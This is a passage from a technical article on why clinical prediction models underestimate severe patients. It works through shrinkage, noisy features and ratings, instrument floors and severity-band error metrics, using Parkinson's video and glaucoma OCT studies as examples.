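The model's allowance for noise is right only when new data are as noisy as the training data. Suppose severity has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, and a sensor measures it directly with a noise variance of 100. The reliability ratio is 0.5, so the best model predicts 20 + 0.5 × (reading − 20). The table shows the results when clinics use this model with better or worse sensors, assuming that severity and noise are normally distributed.

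| Noise variance at the clinic | Average prediction for patients whose true score is 45 | Average true score of patients predicted at 32.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32.5 | 40 |
| 100 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 300 | 32.5 | 26.3 |

The average underestimate for severe patients is the same at all three clinics because it depends on the slope the model learned during training. With the better sensor, a retrained model would predict 40 for patients at 45, so it would underestimate them by 7.5 points less than the old model does. With the worse sensor, the old model's predictions scatter more, and the high ones are too high on average.

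Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, found the same pattern in simulations of models that predict whether a patient has a condition. They developed each model on 2,000 patients, tested it on another 2,000 and repeated this 10,000 times. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread correctly, below 1 when they are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close to the average.

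With one predictor and equal noise in both samples, the slope was 1.00. It fell to a median of 0.38 when the test measurements were noisier, and rose to 3.11 when they were more precise. With the more precise measurements, the probability that the model ranked a patient with the condition above one without it also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75. A hospital with good equipment could therefore get better rankings but still get predictions too close to the average.

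Researchers often measure more carefully than ordinary clinics do. Luijken and colleagues give the example of blood pressure, which researchers often average over several standardised readings, while time and equipment vary in clinical practice.

### Measurements that get worse as the disease does

The reliability ratio assumes the same amount of noise for every patient. In some diseases, severe cases are harder to measure. Islam and colleagues suspected this of people with strong tremor. A model that can't detect the poorer measurements will rely on them too much, while one that can will rely on them less and predict values closer to the average for those patients.

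For example, researchers train models to estimate the visual field in glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, from optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. An OCT scan images the layers of the retina in a few seconds, while a visual field test takes several minutes because the patient has to respond to many small lights. The test's summary score, the mean deviation, is near 0 decibels (dB) in healthy eyes and becomes more negative as sight is lost. A score of −12 dB or lower counts as severe.

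*Effect of Signal-Strength Filtering on 3D Convolutional Neural Network–Based Visual Field Estimation* (Koyama, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) studied 79,803 pairs of scans and visual field tests from 8,511 patients. Each one-point drop in scan signal strength went with a visual field 0.72 to 1.04 dB worse, and the model made larger errors on eyes with weaker signals. On poor scans, a model trained on all scans had an average error 0.44 dB lower at the points of the main visual field test than a model trained the usual way, with poor scans left out. The difference was still 0.39 dB when both training sets were the same size, so the improvement seems to have come from including poor scans as well as from having more data.

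The direction of the errors also fits the theory that noisier features should move predictions towards the mean. When Koyama and colleagues grouped eyes by the measured visual field, weaker signals went with estimates that were too pessimistic for mildly affected eyes and tended to be too optimistic for severely affected ones. The pattern largely disappeared when they grouped eyes by the model's own estimate, so they advise caution about it. But shrinkage would also disappear under that grouping, as it did in the earlier worked example, so the pattern may still reflect shrinkage. Errors in the visual field test could produce it too, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

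Some instruments stop registering change once a disease is advanced. This is called a floor effect, or a ceiling effect if it happens at the top of the instrument's range. Glaucoma thins the layer of nerve fibres in the retina, but other tissue remains after the fibres have gone, so the measured thickness stops falling. The review *Macular Optical Coherence Tomography Imaging in Glaucoma* reports that the thickness of this layer around the optic disc tracks the disease only to a mean deviation of about −8 to −10 dB. *Longitudinal evaluation of advanced glaucoma* reports estimates of the floor ranging from 38 to about 54 micrometres.

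Suppose eyes at −12, −18 and −24 dB all have the same thickness. If 60% of them are at −12, 30% at −18 and 10% at −24, the best prediction for every eye is −15, which is 9 dB too healthy for the worst eyes. With equal numbers at each level, the best prediction would be −18, still 6 dB too healthy for the worst eyes. Averaging repeated scans would not help, because every scan would give the same thickness, and only a measurement that still changes at that stage can tell the eyes apart.

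Such a measurement may exist in glaucoma, though the evidence is mixed. The macular review cites a study of advanced cases by Bowd and collaborators, in which 36% of the measured region was still above the floor for a layer of nerve cells near the centre of the retina, compared with 14% for the nerve fibres around the disc. Another review, *Non-invasive electrophysiology in glaucoma, structure and function*, cites the same finding but states that all OCT thickness measures reach a floor after a loss of 8 to 10 dB.

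The floor may not explain all the difficulty with advanced eyes. In the ten-year follow-up in *Longitudinal evaluation of advanced glaucoma*, scans did not detect worsening in the eyes that had the poorest vision at the start. Yet the average thickness in the study was still about 58 micrometres at the last visit, above every estimate of the floor.

### Noisy ratings in training

Unlike errors in the features, random errors in the ratings cancel out on average, so the model still learns m(x) but needs more patients to do so. When Hutcheon and colleagues moved the noise in their four-person example from blood pressure to the heart measurement, the slope stayed at 1.00, while its standard error rose from 0 to 0.45 and then to 0.89. If n patients would be enough with perfect ratings, noisy ratings require n/R, where R is their reliability ratio. With a reliability of 0.6, 167 patients are needed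 instead of 100, and five severe patients provide about as much information as three with perfect ratings.

At the ends of a scale, rating errors can't cancel out. A rater can mistake a 4 for a 3 on the finger-tapping scale but can't give a 5. If 10% of patients who are truly at grade 4 receive a 3 and the rest receive a 4, the group's average rating is 3.9. The model will learn this slightly low value however many patients it trains on.

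### Noisy ratings in testing

Noisy ratings do more damage to the measured error in the top band. Imagine a test set with 200 patients whose true grade is 3 and 40 whose true grade is 4. Raters score 10% of the first group one grade too high and 10% of the second group one grade too low. The 56 patients rated 4 are then 20 whose true grade is 3 and 36 whose true grade is 4. A perfect model would predict 3 for those 20, and the audit would count each prediction as one point too low. The model's signed bias in the top band would therefore be −20/56, or about −0.36.

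Rarity increases this apparent bias because patients just below the top band outnumber the severe ones, so those who enter it by mistake make up a larger share of it. If there were 200 patients at each grade, the same error rates would put 20 misplaced patients among 180 correctly rated ones, and the apparent bias would be only −0.10.

A similar calculation works for a continuous scale. In the earlier worked example, the model underestimated patients with a score of 45 by 12.5 points on average. If those scores were ratings with a reliability ratio of 0.8, the patients' true severity would average 20 + 0.8 × 25 = 40, so 5 of the 12.5 points would come from error in the ratings and 7.5 from the model.

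If a second rater scored the same patients independently, the average of the new scores would also be 40. This is regression to the mean, which Fontanari and Santos (2026) describe as the tendency for extreme first measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average. They warn that it can make random noise look like a treatment effect. In an audit, it can make rating errors look like model errors.

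Ratings may also be noisiest for the sickest patients. Koyama, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter OCT-Based Visual Field Representations via Segmentation-Free 3D CNNs* that visual field results vary considerably between tests, especially in advanced disease. They fitted a straight line to each eye's results over time and measured how far individual results lay from it. The distance was 1.13 dB for the mean deviation from the visual field test and 0.79 dB for the model's estimates from scans.

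A model that shrinks its predictions also shrinks their fluctuations, so the steadier series isn't necessarily more accurate. The comparison still gives a rough idea of how much label noise matters. A similar model in the signal-strength study had an average absolute error of 2.62 dB for the same score. Fluctuation between tests is probably a minor part of that error overall, though its share could be larger in severe eyes.

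### Noise, bias and variance

The earlier formula split the expected squared error into the distance between the prediction and m(x) and the variance of scores around m(x). The first part can be split again by imagining that researchers train the same type of model many times, on a new sample of patients each time:

expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

**Noise** is the variance of the recorded scores around m(x). **Bias** is the gap between m(x) and the average prediction of the retrained models. **Variance** is the scatter of their predictions around that average.

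A model that predicts m(x) exactly has no bias in this formula, but it still underestimates patients whose true scores are high. Bias here is therefore different from the signed bias of a severity band. The three parts add up exactly for all patients together or for a group defined by the model's inputs, but not within a severity band, because the noise no longer averages zero when patients are selected by their scores.

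Variance usually falls roughly as 1/n, so more data can remove it. Adding severe patients also reduces the bias from penalties and minimum leaf sizes, which matter less in a larger group. If the model has the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, more data won't help and developers need a more flexible model. Feature noise, floor effects and rating errors remain in either case, and only better measurements can reduce them.

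*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) applies this split to groups of people that a classifier treats unequally. Variance can differ between groups because their sample sizes differ, and collecting more examples from the smaller group may resolve this. But if the noise differs between groups, no model can equalise their error rates without new information, unless it has more bias or variance than the best possible model. In a clinical model, that extra bias or variance would make predictions for some patients less accurate than the data allow.

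Researchers can estimate variance by retraining a model on different samples and comparing its predictions for the same patient. Noise and bias, the other two parts of the error, are harder to measure because both depend on the best possible model, which is usually unknown, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out for classifiers. In practice, researchers have to change one factor at a time and check whether the error in the severe band changes.

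### Experiments that separate the causes

The table shows how the error in the severe band should respond to three changes if a single cause were responsible for it.

| Change | Too few severe patients | Noisy features | Instrument floor | Noisy test ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on more patients, with the same mix of severity | Falls | No change | No change | No change |
| Average repeated feature measurements, then retrain and retest | Little change | Falls | No change | No change |
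| Average several independent ratings of each test patient | Little change | Little change | Little change | Falls |

Researchers can often try the first test without recruiting anyone, by training on a quarter, a half and all of their data. If the error for severe patients is still falling at the full size, more data would probably help. If it has levelled off, something else is causing the error. Each training set must have the same mix of severity, because adding only severe patients also raises the predictions for everyone whose features are ambiguous. That could reduce the error in the severe band even if small-sample error wasn't contributing to it. The simulation by Kowatsch and colleagues can't substitute for this test, because it varied only the share of rare cases.

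The second test requires retraining because the amount of shrinkage depends on the noise in the training data. Averaging the measurements only at test time would make the predictions scatter less, but the average underestimate at each true score would stay the same.

An error table alone can't distinguish these causes. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning visual field global index prediction with optical coherence tomography parameters*, predicted mean deviation from thickness measurements and patients' ages. The MAE was 1.76 dB in eyes with no measured loss, 2.05 in mild glaucoma, 2.17 in moderate glaucoma and 3.58 in severe glaucoma. Scarcity could explain the higher error in severe eyes, since they made up only 69 of the 684 training eyes. So could the floor on nerve-fibre thickness, ordinary shrinkage or the variability of visual field tests in advanced disease. The difference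 could also be partly chance, because the test set had only four severe eyes. Their absolute errors had a standard deviation of 2.75 dB, so the standard error of their average is about 1.4 dB.

*Automated learning of glaucomatous visual fields from OCT images* (Koyama, Ueno and colleagues, 2025) provides a more informative comparison, within the same patients. It estimated sensitivity at 52 points of the visual field from scans centred on the macula. For points on the nasal side of the field, the scan covers a long stretch of the relevant nerve fibres, and the estimates stayed fairly accurate even in eyes with severe disease. For points on the far side of the blind spot, many of the fibres lie outside the scan, and the errors grew in advanced disease. Both sets of estimates came from the same eyes and the same network, so the number of severe patients can't explain the difference. Missing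 information in the features is the more likely cause, unless severe loss at those outer points was much rarer in the training data.

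## How error is measured for each severity group

Most of the evidence on severe patients comes from tables that list a model's error in each severity band. The choice of bands and averages affects which model looks best. Because of shrinkage, even the best possible model looks biased in these tables.

### A motor score from a video of walking

In *Gait video-based prediction of unified Parkinson's disease rating scale score* (2023), Eguchi, Takigawa and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a Parkinson's motor score from a video of the patient walking. The score is the sum of a neurologist's ratings of movement, posture, stiffness, tremor and speech. It runs from 0 to 108, and higher scores mean more severe symptoms.

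Eguchi and colleagues used 737 videos of 74 patients, filmed at a Japanese hospital between 2013 and 2021. They excluded patients who couldn't walk even with help. They took a network already trained to recognise 400 human actions in other footage and adjusted it to minimise squared error on the motor score. The network received 16 still frames from ten seconds of each video.

The researchers used 591 videos for training, 73 for choosing settings and 73 for testing. They acknowledge that the results may be too optimistic because they divided the data by video rather than by patient. On the test videos, the mean absolute error (MAE) was 6.9 points and R² was 0.59.

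The table gives their results in five bands. The signed bias is the difference between the two means. The last column shows the result of the earlier shrinkage formula, −(1 − R²)(y − mean), with a test-set mean of 23.7.

| True score | Videos | Mean true score | Mean predicted score | MAE | Signed bias | Bias expected from shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 7.8 | +7.6 | +7.3 |
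| 11–20 | 29 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 4.2 | +2.0 | +3.1 |
| 21–30 | 13 | 26.0 | 27.0 | 5.6 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 31–40 | 11 | 35.5 | 30.5 | 8.5 | −5.0 | −4.9 |
| 41–108 | 10 | 47.7 | 33.7 | 14.0 | −14.0 | −9.9 |

MAE and signed bias are most useful together. In the top band they are the same size, so the model underestimated all ten videos. In the 21–30 band, the bias is 1.0 but the MAE is 5.6, so the model made sizeable errors in both directions that mostly cancelled out. Over all 73 videos, the signed bias is −0.7.

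Eguchi and colleagues attribute the poor results for severe patients to limited data, since only 108 of the 737 videos had a score above 40. But the model also did badly on the mildest patients, overestimating their scores by 7.6 points. The mildest and most severe bands have the same number of test videos, and probably similar numbers in training, so the number of examples can't explain why the error is almost twice as large in the severe band. Distance from the mean explains part of the difference, because the severe videos are 24 points from the mean and the mildest are 18.

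The shrinkage formula comes close to the observed bias in the 0–10 and 31–40 bands without using the number of training examples. Shrinkage is also expected because the videos contain little information about some parts of the score. Eguchi and colleagues trained separate models for four groups of symptoms. R² was 0.77 for posture, balance and walking, but 0.0 for tremor. Parkinson's rest tremor has four to seven cycles a second, and the network received fewer than two frames a second.

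In the top band, the underestimate is about 4 points larger than the formula predicts. The scarcity of videos could explain the difference, especially as the few in this band are spread across 68 points of the scale. Other possible explanations are chance and the formula's assumption that scores are normally distributed, which may not hold at the severe end.

### Uncertainty in a band of ten videos

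The absolute errors in the top band have a standard deviation of 4.6, so the standard error of their average is 4.6 / √10, or 1.45. With ten observations, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.26 standard errors either side of the average, from 10.7 to 17.3. The interval for the 11–20 band is 2.9 to 5.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between these two bands. However, the 9.9 points expected from shrinkage are only just below the top band's interval.

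This calculation treats the ten videos as independent, and they may not be. Patients in the study had ten videos each on average, and some had many more, so several of the ten may show the same person. A model that misjudges someone's walk in one video will probably misjudge it in the next, so the second video adds little information. If each patient contributes m videos, and the errors for one patient have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

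1 + (m − 1)ρ

For example, suppose the ten videos came from four patients, an average of 2.5 each, with a correlation of 0.6. The factor is 1.9, so the ten videos provide about as much information as five independent ones. With only four patients, the interval also extends 3.18 standard errors instead of 2.26, so it would run from 7.6 to 20.4, which easily includes 9.9.

Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation between a patient's videos by resampling patients. They draw patients at random, allowing repeats, keep all of each patient's videos, and recalculate the error. Repeating this many times shows how much the error varies. But no method can estimate the error precisely from four patients. Retraining the model adds further variation, which Puetz and colleagues found to be greatest where data were sparse.

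### Many-shot, medium-shot and few-shot regions

Papers on training methods usually report the average error in three regions of the scale, a convention that comes from *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2021). The many-shot region consists of bins with more than 100 training examples, the medium-shot region of bins with 20 to 100, and the few-shot region of bins with fewer than 20.

In the gait study, grouping scores by their number of training examples could hide opposite errors in mild and severe patients. If the training videos had the same mix of scores as the test videos, the 11–20 and 21–30 bands would each have more than 100 training videos, and the other three would each have between 80 and 90. Those three would form a single medium-shot region with an MAE of 10.0 and a signed bias of −3.8. Readers could not tell from either figure that the model overestimated the mildest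 patients by 7.6 points and underestimated the sickest by 14. The same problem arises with potassium in the ECG data that Nie and colleagues used, where dangerously low and dangerously high values both fall mainly in the few-shot region.

As in the earlier potassium example, narrower bins would change the labels. With one-point bins, each score from 11 to 20 would have about 24 training videos and count as medium-shot, and nearly all other scores would be few-shot.

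Puetz and colleagues also object that models can't be ranked by their errors in three regions. They illustrate this with four artificial models whose error at each score is known. One has the largest error where data are dense and the smallest in the medium-shot and few-shot regions. Whether it is the best of the four depends on how much each region matters, and shot-based reporting has no rule for weighting them. Averaging the three errors would put this model ahead of one that is mediocre everywhere (2.13 versus 2.88), but there is no particular reason to weight the regions equally.

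### Balanced MAE and its scaled version

**Balanced MAE** (bMAE) replaces the regions with equal-width bins and gives every bin the same weight. If there are K bins and MAEₖ is the MAE among test patients in bin k, then

bMAE = (MAE₁ + MAE₂ + … + MAEₖ) / K, with the sum running over all K bins

The equal-band average for the gait study's five bands is (7.8 + 4.2 + 5.6 + 8.5 + 14.0) / 5, or 8.0, compared with an ordinary MAE of 6.9. The average is only an approximation because the top band is much wider than the others.

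Ren and colleagues introduced the name "balanced MAE" after noticing that the test set of a popular benchmark for estimating age from photographs contained few children and old people. Researchers had been reporting ordinary MAE because they assumed the test set was balanced. A standard model had an MAE of 8.06 years and a balanced MAE of 13.92 years.

Balanced MAE is useful for comparing results from places with different mixes of patients. Puetz and colleagues tested their four artificial models on data that ranged from evenly spread to highly concentrated. As the mix changed, ordinary MAE ranked the models in three different orders, while balanced MAE always ranked them in the same order. However, these models had no random error. In a small clinical test set, a bin may contain only one or two patients and still count as much as a bin with 29.

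The result also depends on the bins. Puetz and colleagues set their width with a standard formula:

bin width = 2 × IQR / ∛N

Here N is the number of test cases and IQR is the range covered by the middle half of the scores. In the gait study that range appears to be about 20 points, which gives a bin width of 9.6 points, close to the ten-point bands in the table. At that width, the ten most severe videos would be split among two or more bins.

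Balanced MAE is in the units of the scale, so it can't be compared between a motor score and a potassium concentration. Puetz and colleagues therefore divide it by the balanced MAE of a model that gives every patient the median training score. They call the result the **balanced mean absolute scaled error** (bMASE):

bMASE = bMAE of the model / bMAE of the constant prediction

A bMASE below 1 means the model has a lower average band error than the constant prediction. The median in the gait study is probably close to 20. Predicting 20 for every video would give band errors of 14.2, 4.0, 6.0, 15.5 and 27.7, which average 13.5. The bMASE is therefore 8.0 / 13.5, or about 0.6.

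That figure can be misleading because a constant prediction is easy to beat at the ends of the scale. The gait model's error in the top band is half the constant's, but still 14 points. In the 11–20 band, the constant is slightly more accurate than the model.

Both balanced measures produce a single ranking by treating every part of the scale as equally important, a judgement that a clinic might reasonably disagree with. Reporting the error for each part as well lets readers apply their own weights. *Balanced Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Imbalanced Regression* (2025), for example, reports balanced MAE both overall and within each shot region.

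### Grouping by true score or by predicted score

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, each has a true score of 10, 25 or 40 and one of three types of walk, which are distinguishable on camera. The model's only input is the type of walk. Its best prediction for each type is the average true score of patients who walk that way, which is 15, 25 or 35. The table shows the number of patients with each combination of walk and true score.

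| Prediction | True score 10 | True score 25 | True score 40 | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 16 | 2 | 15 |
| 25 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| **Average prediction** | 16.1 | 21.9 | 29.7 | |
| **Signed bias** | +6.1 | −3.1 | −10.3 | |

Each row groups patients by predicted score. The model is **calibrated**, meaning that the prediction in every row equals the average true score. Each column groups the same patients by true score, and within these groups the model seems to overestimate mild patients and underestimate severe ones by 10.3 points.

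Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains the effect with supermarket sales. Forecasts can't be below zero, so for products that sell no units on a given day, every forecast is either exact or too high. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts therefore look biased for those products. The same is true for patients with a true score of 0.

The size and direction of the apparent bias depend on the other patients' scores. In Tichy's example, a small dealer who sells ten luxury cars in a day has probably beaten the forecast, while a supermarket that sells ten bottles of orange juice has probably fallen short of it. Similarly, in the earlier worked example, where the mean was 20 and R² was 0.5, patients with a true score of 30 received an average prediction of 25. On a ward where the mean is 45, a calibrated model with the same R² would predict an average of 37.5 for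 patients with that true score.

Eguchi and colleagues' table groups videos by true score, but its means and standard deviations are enough to estimate the model's errors with videos grouped by predicted score instead. Combining the bands gives a variance of about 188 for the true scores, 87 for the predictions and 76 for the errors. The variance of the errors is the sum of the other two variances minus twice the covariance of true and predicted scores, so the covariance is about 100.

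Dividing the covariance by the variance of the true scores gives a slope of 0.53, so predictions rose by about half a point for each extra point of true severity. Dividing it by the variance of the predictions gives a slope of 1.15, so true severity rose by 1.15 points for each extra predicted point. A calibrated model would have a second slope of 1. The standard error of this slope is at least 0.11, so the difference from 1 could easily be chance.

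On this estimate, videos with a predicted score of 34 have true scores that average about 36. In the top severity band, predictions also average about 34 (33.7), but true scores average 47.7. The model therefore looks close to calibrated when videos are grouped by predicted score, but badly biased when they are grouped by true score. A straight-line fit could miss poor calibration at the extremes, and calibration may be worse for patients who weren't in the training data.

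Whether to group results by predicted or true score depends on the question. A clinician who has a prediction and wants to know the patient's likely true score needs results grouped by predicted score. A health service that wants to know what will happen to its severely ill patients needs them grouped by true score. In the invented example, a clinic that referred everyone with a prediction of 35 would refer 15 patients, of whom 10 (67%) have a true score of 40. Those 10 are only 59% of the 17 patients with a true score of 40.

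Tichy argues that evaluators should stop expecting predictions to match the outcome on average at each outcome value. That is sound advice for deciding whether a model is faulty, but the shortfall can still harm patients, because the seven who miss a referral are severely ill. Calibration is also not enough to make a model useful. A model that predicted 20.5, the overall average, for all 100 patients would be calibrated but would not identify any of the severe ones.

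### The forecaster's dilemma

When people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting a disaster becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the **forecaster's dilemma**. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after the public received no warning. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

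Hospitals create the same incentive to exaggerate predictions if they choose models by their error on severe patients, as in the simulation described earlier. In the invented example, adding 10 points to every prediction would reduce the MAE among patients with a score of 40 from 10.3 to 6.2, but raise the overall MAE from 6.7 to 11.1. The incentive is strongest when the features predict severity poorly. In Lerch and colleagues' simulations, the exaggerated forecast scored worse even on extreme cases when the signal was strong enough.

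Selecting cases by predicted score doesn't fully solve the problem when two models are compared. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes an agency that compares two rainfall forecasts only when a forecast reaches 20 mm. Forecasters can then influence which cases count, for example by predicting 19.9 mm to avoid a comparison.

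Taggart's alternative is to score every case but count only the part of the squared error that lies above a threshold, a:

- If the prediction and the true score are both below a, the score is 0.
- If both are above a, it is the ordinary squared error.
- If only the true score is above a, it is (true score − a)².
- If only the prediction is above a, it is (prediction − a)² + 2(prediction − a)(a − true score).

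The last rule penalises false alarms, so the best prediction is still the average true score of similar patients, and exaggerating doesn't help. The table compares the two versions of the invented model, with a threshold of 30 for Taggart's score.

| Measure | Calibrated model | Same model plus 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, all patients | 6.7 | 11.1 |
| MAE, true score 40 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| Balanced MAE | 7.4 | 9.7 |
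| Taggart's score | 13.3 | 47.0 |

The calibrated model also has the lowest balanced MAE, because patients with scores of 10 and 25 account for two-thirds of the metric's weight. But exaggerated predictions can still score better in less obvious cases. Gneiting proves that when errors are weighted by the true outcome, the best prediction becomes the one that would be best if outcomes occurred in the weighted proportions.

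For example, suppose that 70% of patients who walk in a certain way have a score of 10 and 30% have a score of 40. Predicting 10 for all of them gives the lowest ordinary MAE. If scores of 10 are four times as common as scores of 40 in the whole test set, balanced MAE gives each patient at 40 four times the weight of a patient at 10. The best prediction for these patients is then 40, which is 30 points too high for most of them. A model with a lower balanced MAE may therefore be less useful to a clinician who takes its predictions at face value.

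### Separating severity from demographic differences

As the depression figures suggested, a gap in error between men and women can come from differences in severity alone. Imagine that a model has an MAE of 4 for mild patients, 6 for moderate ones and 14 for severe ones, regardless of sex. If 30% of the men are mild, 40% moderate and 30% severe, their overall MAE is 7.8. If 60% of the women are mild, 30% moderate and 10% severe, theirs is 5.6. An audit by sex alone would show a gap of 2.2 points, even though the model is equally accurate for men and women with the same severity.

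Standardising by severity removes the effect of the mix. The auditor calculates the MAE in each band for each sex, then averages the bands using the same weights for both:

standardised MAE = sum over bands of (common share of the band × the group's MAE in that band)

With equal numbers of men and women, the common shares of the severity bands are 45%, 35% and 20%, and the standardised MAE is 6.7 for both sexes. Weighting every band equally instead would give each sex's balanced MAE.

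Differences in severity can also hide a real gap in error between groups. In the next table, the model's error is one point larger for women than for men in every severity band.

| | Men's share | Women's share | Men's MAE | Women's MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | 60% | 4 | 5 |
| Moderate | 40% | 30% | 6 | 7 |
| Severe | 30% | 10% | 14 | 15 |
| **Overall** | | | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| **Standardised** | | | 6.7 | 7.7 |

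The ordinary averages suggest that the model works better for women, and the standardised ones show that it works worse.

Standardising needs enough patients in every band. A test set with 100 women would include only ten in the severe band, and with errors as variable as those in the top band of the gait study, a one-point difference would be undetectable. If the bands are wide, the men in the severe band may also have higher scores than the women, in which case some of the difference in severity remains after standardising.

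Grouping by true score has the same drawback for subgroups as for patients overall. Suppose women have an average score of 15 and men 25, and a calibrated model can tell them apart and has an R² of 0.5 within each sex. The model shrinks each prediction towards the average for that patient's sex, so among patients with a true score of 35, women receive an average prediction of 25 and men 30. Standardising would show a larger error for severe women, even though the model is calibrated for both sexes. The difference could still affect who is offered treatment. If a clinic offered it at a predicted score of 30, men would on average reach that threshold at a true score of 35 and women at 45.

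## A close look at one study: Parkinson's severity from home videos

The 2023 finger-tapping study by Islam and colleagues has few severe cases, noisy measurements, imperfect ratings and small demographic subgroups. The researchers suggested causes for their model's errors, and their published figures are detailed enough to check some of those explanations.

### From webcam video to predicted score

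The study had 250 participants, 172 with Parkinson's disease and 78 without. Most recorded themselves at home through a website, and 48 did so in a clinic. Each person tapped with the left and right hand in turn, and the researchers treated each hand as a separate video. They removed 11 videos in quality checks, leaving 489.

The three neurologists who rated the videos all agreed on only 30.7% of them. For 38 videos, no two neurologists agreed, so the researchers used the rounded average of the three ratings for those.

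MediaPipe, a hand-tracking program, located the wrist, thumb tip and index fingertip in each frame. The lines from the wrist to the two fingertips form an angle that opens and closes with every tap. Software found the peaks in this angle to separate one tap from the next, then computed 65 features describing speed, width, rhythm, pauses and wrist movement. The final model used 22 of them. The spread of tapping speeds correlated most strongly with severity, at −0.56. Healthy people speed up and brake sharply within each tap, so their speeds vary more.

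The model was LightGBM, which, like XGBoost, adds together the predictions of many small decision trees. In each round of testing, the researchers left out both videos of one person and trained on everyone else, which is a stricter test than the gait study's split by video. They compared seven types of model this way and chose LightGBM because it had the lowest MAE, 0.58. That figure is slightly optimistic because they used the same test results to choose the model. The highest MAE was only 0.62, which suggests that the type of model was not what limited accuracy.

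### Overall accuracy

The table compares the model with human raters. The non-experts were a medical graduate and a trainee neurologist, both certified to use the rating scale. Islam and colleagues report the first three rows, and the last row follows from the number of videos at each score.

| Comparison | MAE | Mean squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neurologist with another | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
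| Model with consensus score | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Non-experts with consensus score | 0.83 | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Predicting 1 for every video | 0.76 | 1.04 | none |

The researchers conclude that the model may be better than non-specialists at assessing finger tapping, but predicting 1 for every video also gives a lower error than the non-experts' ratings. The rater comparisons leave out videos that a neurologist found difficult to rate, so the sets of videos differ somewhat. The non-experts' correlation of 0.61 is close to the model's, so they ranked the videos almost as well. They probably made larger errors because they were consistently stricter or more lenient than the neurologists, or because they used extreme scores more often. The model had an advantage because it learned from the neurologists' ratings and could predict fractions near the middle of the scale.

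The comparison with neurologists is also uneven. The study compared the model with a consensus of three neurologists, but compared each neurologist with a single colleague, whose ratings are noisier than a consensus. The model has a higher absolute error than the neurologists but a lower squared error, as one would expect if its predictions avoid the extremes.

The agreement between neurologists gives an estimate of the label noise. If single ratings correlate at 0.72, the average of three has a reliability of

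3 × 0.72 / (1 + 2 × 0.72) = 0.89

This is close to the intra-class correlation of 0.88 that the study reports. About 12% of the variation in consensus scores would then be rating error. The model leaves 57% of the variation unexplained, so rating error accounts for only about a fifth of its squared error. The true share could be higher, because all three neurologists watched the same recording and a poor camera angle could have misled them all.

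### Errors at both ends of the scale

In the dataset, 108 videos had a score of 0, 181 a score of 1, 141 a score of 2, 54 a score of 3 and five a score of 4. After rounding, the model never predicted a 4 correctly. Islam and colleagues suggest that the shortage of severe videos contributed to this. But the model also rated 63% of the videos with a score of 0 as a 1, even though there were many videos with a score of 0.

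The study reports accuracy at each score through a confusion matrix, which counts rounded predictions, but its summary figures let us estimate the unrounded errors. The true scores have a mean of 1.32 and a variance of 0.94, so a mean squared error of 0.536 gives an R² of 0.43. The squared correlation between predicted and true scores is also 0.43. The two match only if the predictions are close to calibrated, at least in a straight-line fit of true scores on predictions. The earlier result that slope equals R² therefore applies, and predictions rise by about 0.43 points for each extra point of true severity.

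The next table is based on the assumption that average predictions lie on this line and individual predictions are normally distributed around it. The assumed standard deviation is 0.48, calculated with the formula in the earlier worked example.

| True score | Videos | Estimated average prediction | Estimated bias | Estimated MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 0.75 | +0.75 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 181 | 1.18 | +0.18 | 0.41 |
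| 2 | 141 | 1.61 | −0.39 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 54 | 2.04 | −0.96 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.47 | −1.53 | 1.53 |

These estimates agree well with other results in the paper. They imply an overall MAE of 0.59 (the paper reports 0.58), with 49% of rounded predictions correct (reported as 51%) and 18 videos with errors above 1.5 points (reported as 15). They also imply that the model would rate 64% of the videos at score 0 as a 1, almost exactly the reported share. The estimate for score 4 is the least certain, because its five videos have almost no influence on these totals.

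Shrinkage explains the errors at score 0 better than rarity does. Score 0 has twice as many videos as score 3, and more than the 100 that benchmarks require for a many-shot bin, yet its estimated MAE is higher than at scores 1 and 2. A score of 0 is 1.32 points below the mean, and the model retains only 43% of that distance, so its average prediction for these videos is 0.75, which rounds to 1.

One might object that score 1 is more common than score 0, so ambiguous videos would tilt towards 1. A rough calculation suggests that this matters little. Suppose the features together act as one noisy measurement of severity. With a true variance of 0.94, an R² of 0.43 implies a noise variance of 1.24. If all five scores were equally common, the true scores would have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, and the slope would be

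2 / (2 + 1.24) = 0.62

The average prediction at score 0 would then be 0.77, almost the same as before. At score 4 it would rise from 2.47 to 3.23, and the underestimate would fall from 1.53 points to 0.77. On these assumptions, the small share of severe videos accounts for about half of the underestimate at score 4 and none of the overestimate at score 0.

Even the larger underestimate would make correct predictions of 4 very unlikely. A prediction must be at least 3.5 to round to 4, and under the same assumptions only about 2% of videos at score 4 would reach that threshold. The model would miss all five of these videos about 92% of the time.

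Having only five examples could lower the predictions further. The researchers did not tune the minimum leaf size, which is 20 by default in LightGBM. If they kept the default, any leaf with the five most severe videos also held at least 15 others, as in the earlier tree example. That limit would not affect score 0, which has enough videos to fill several leaves.

### Video quality and hand tracking

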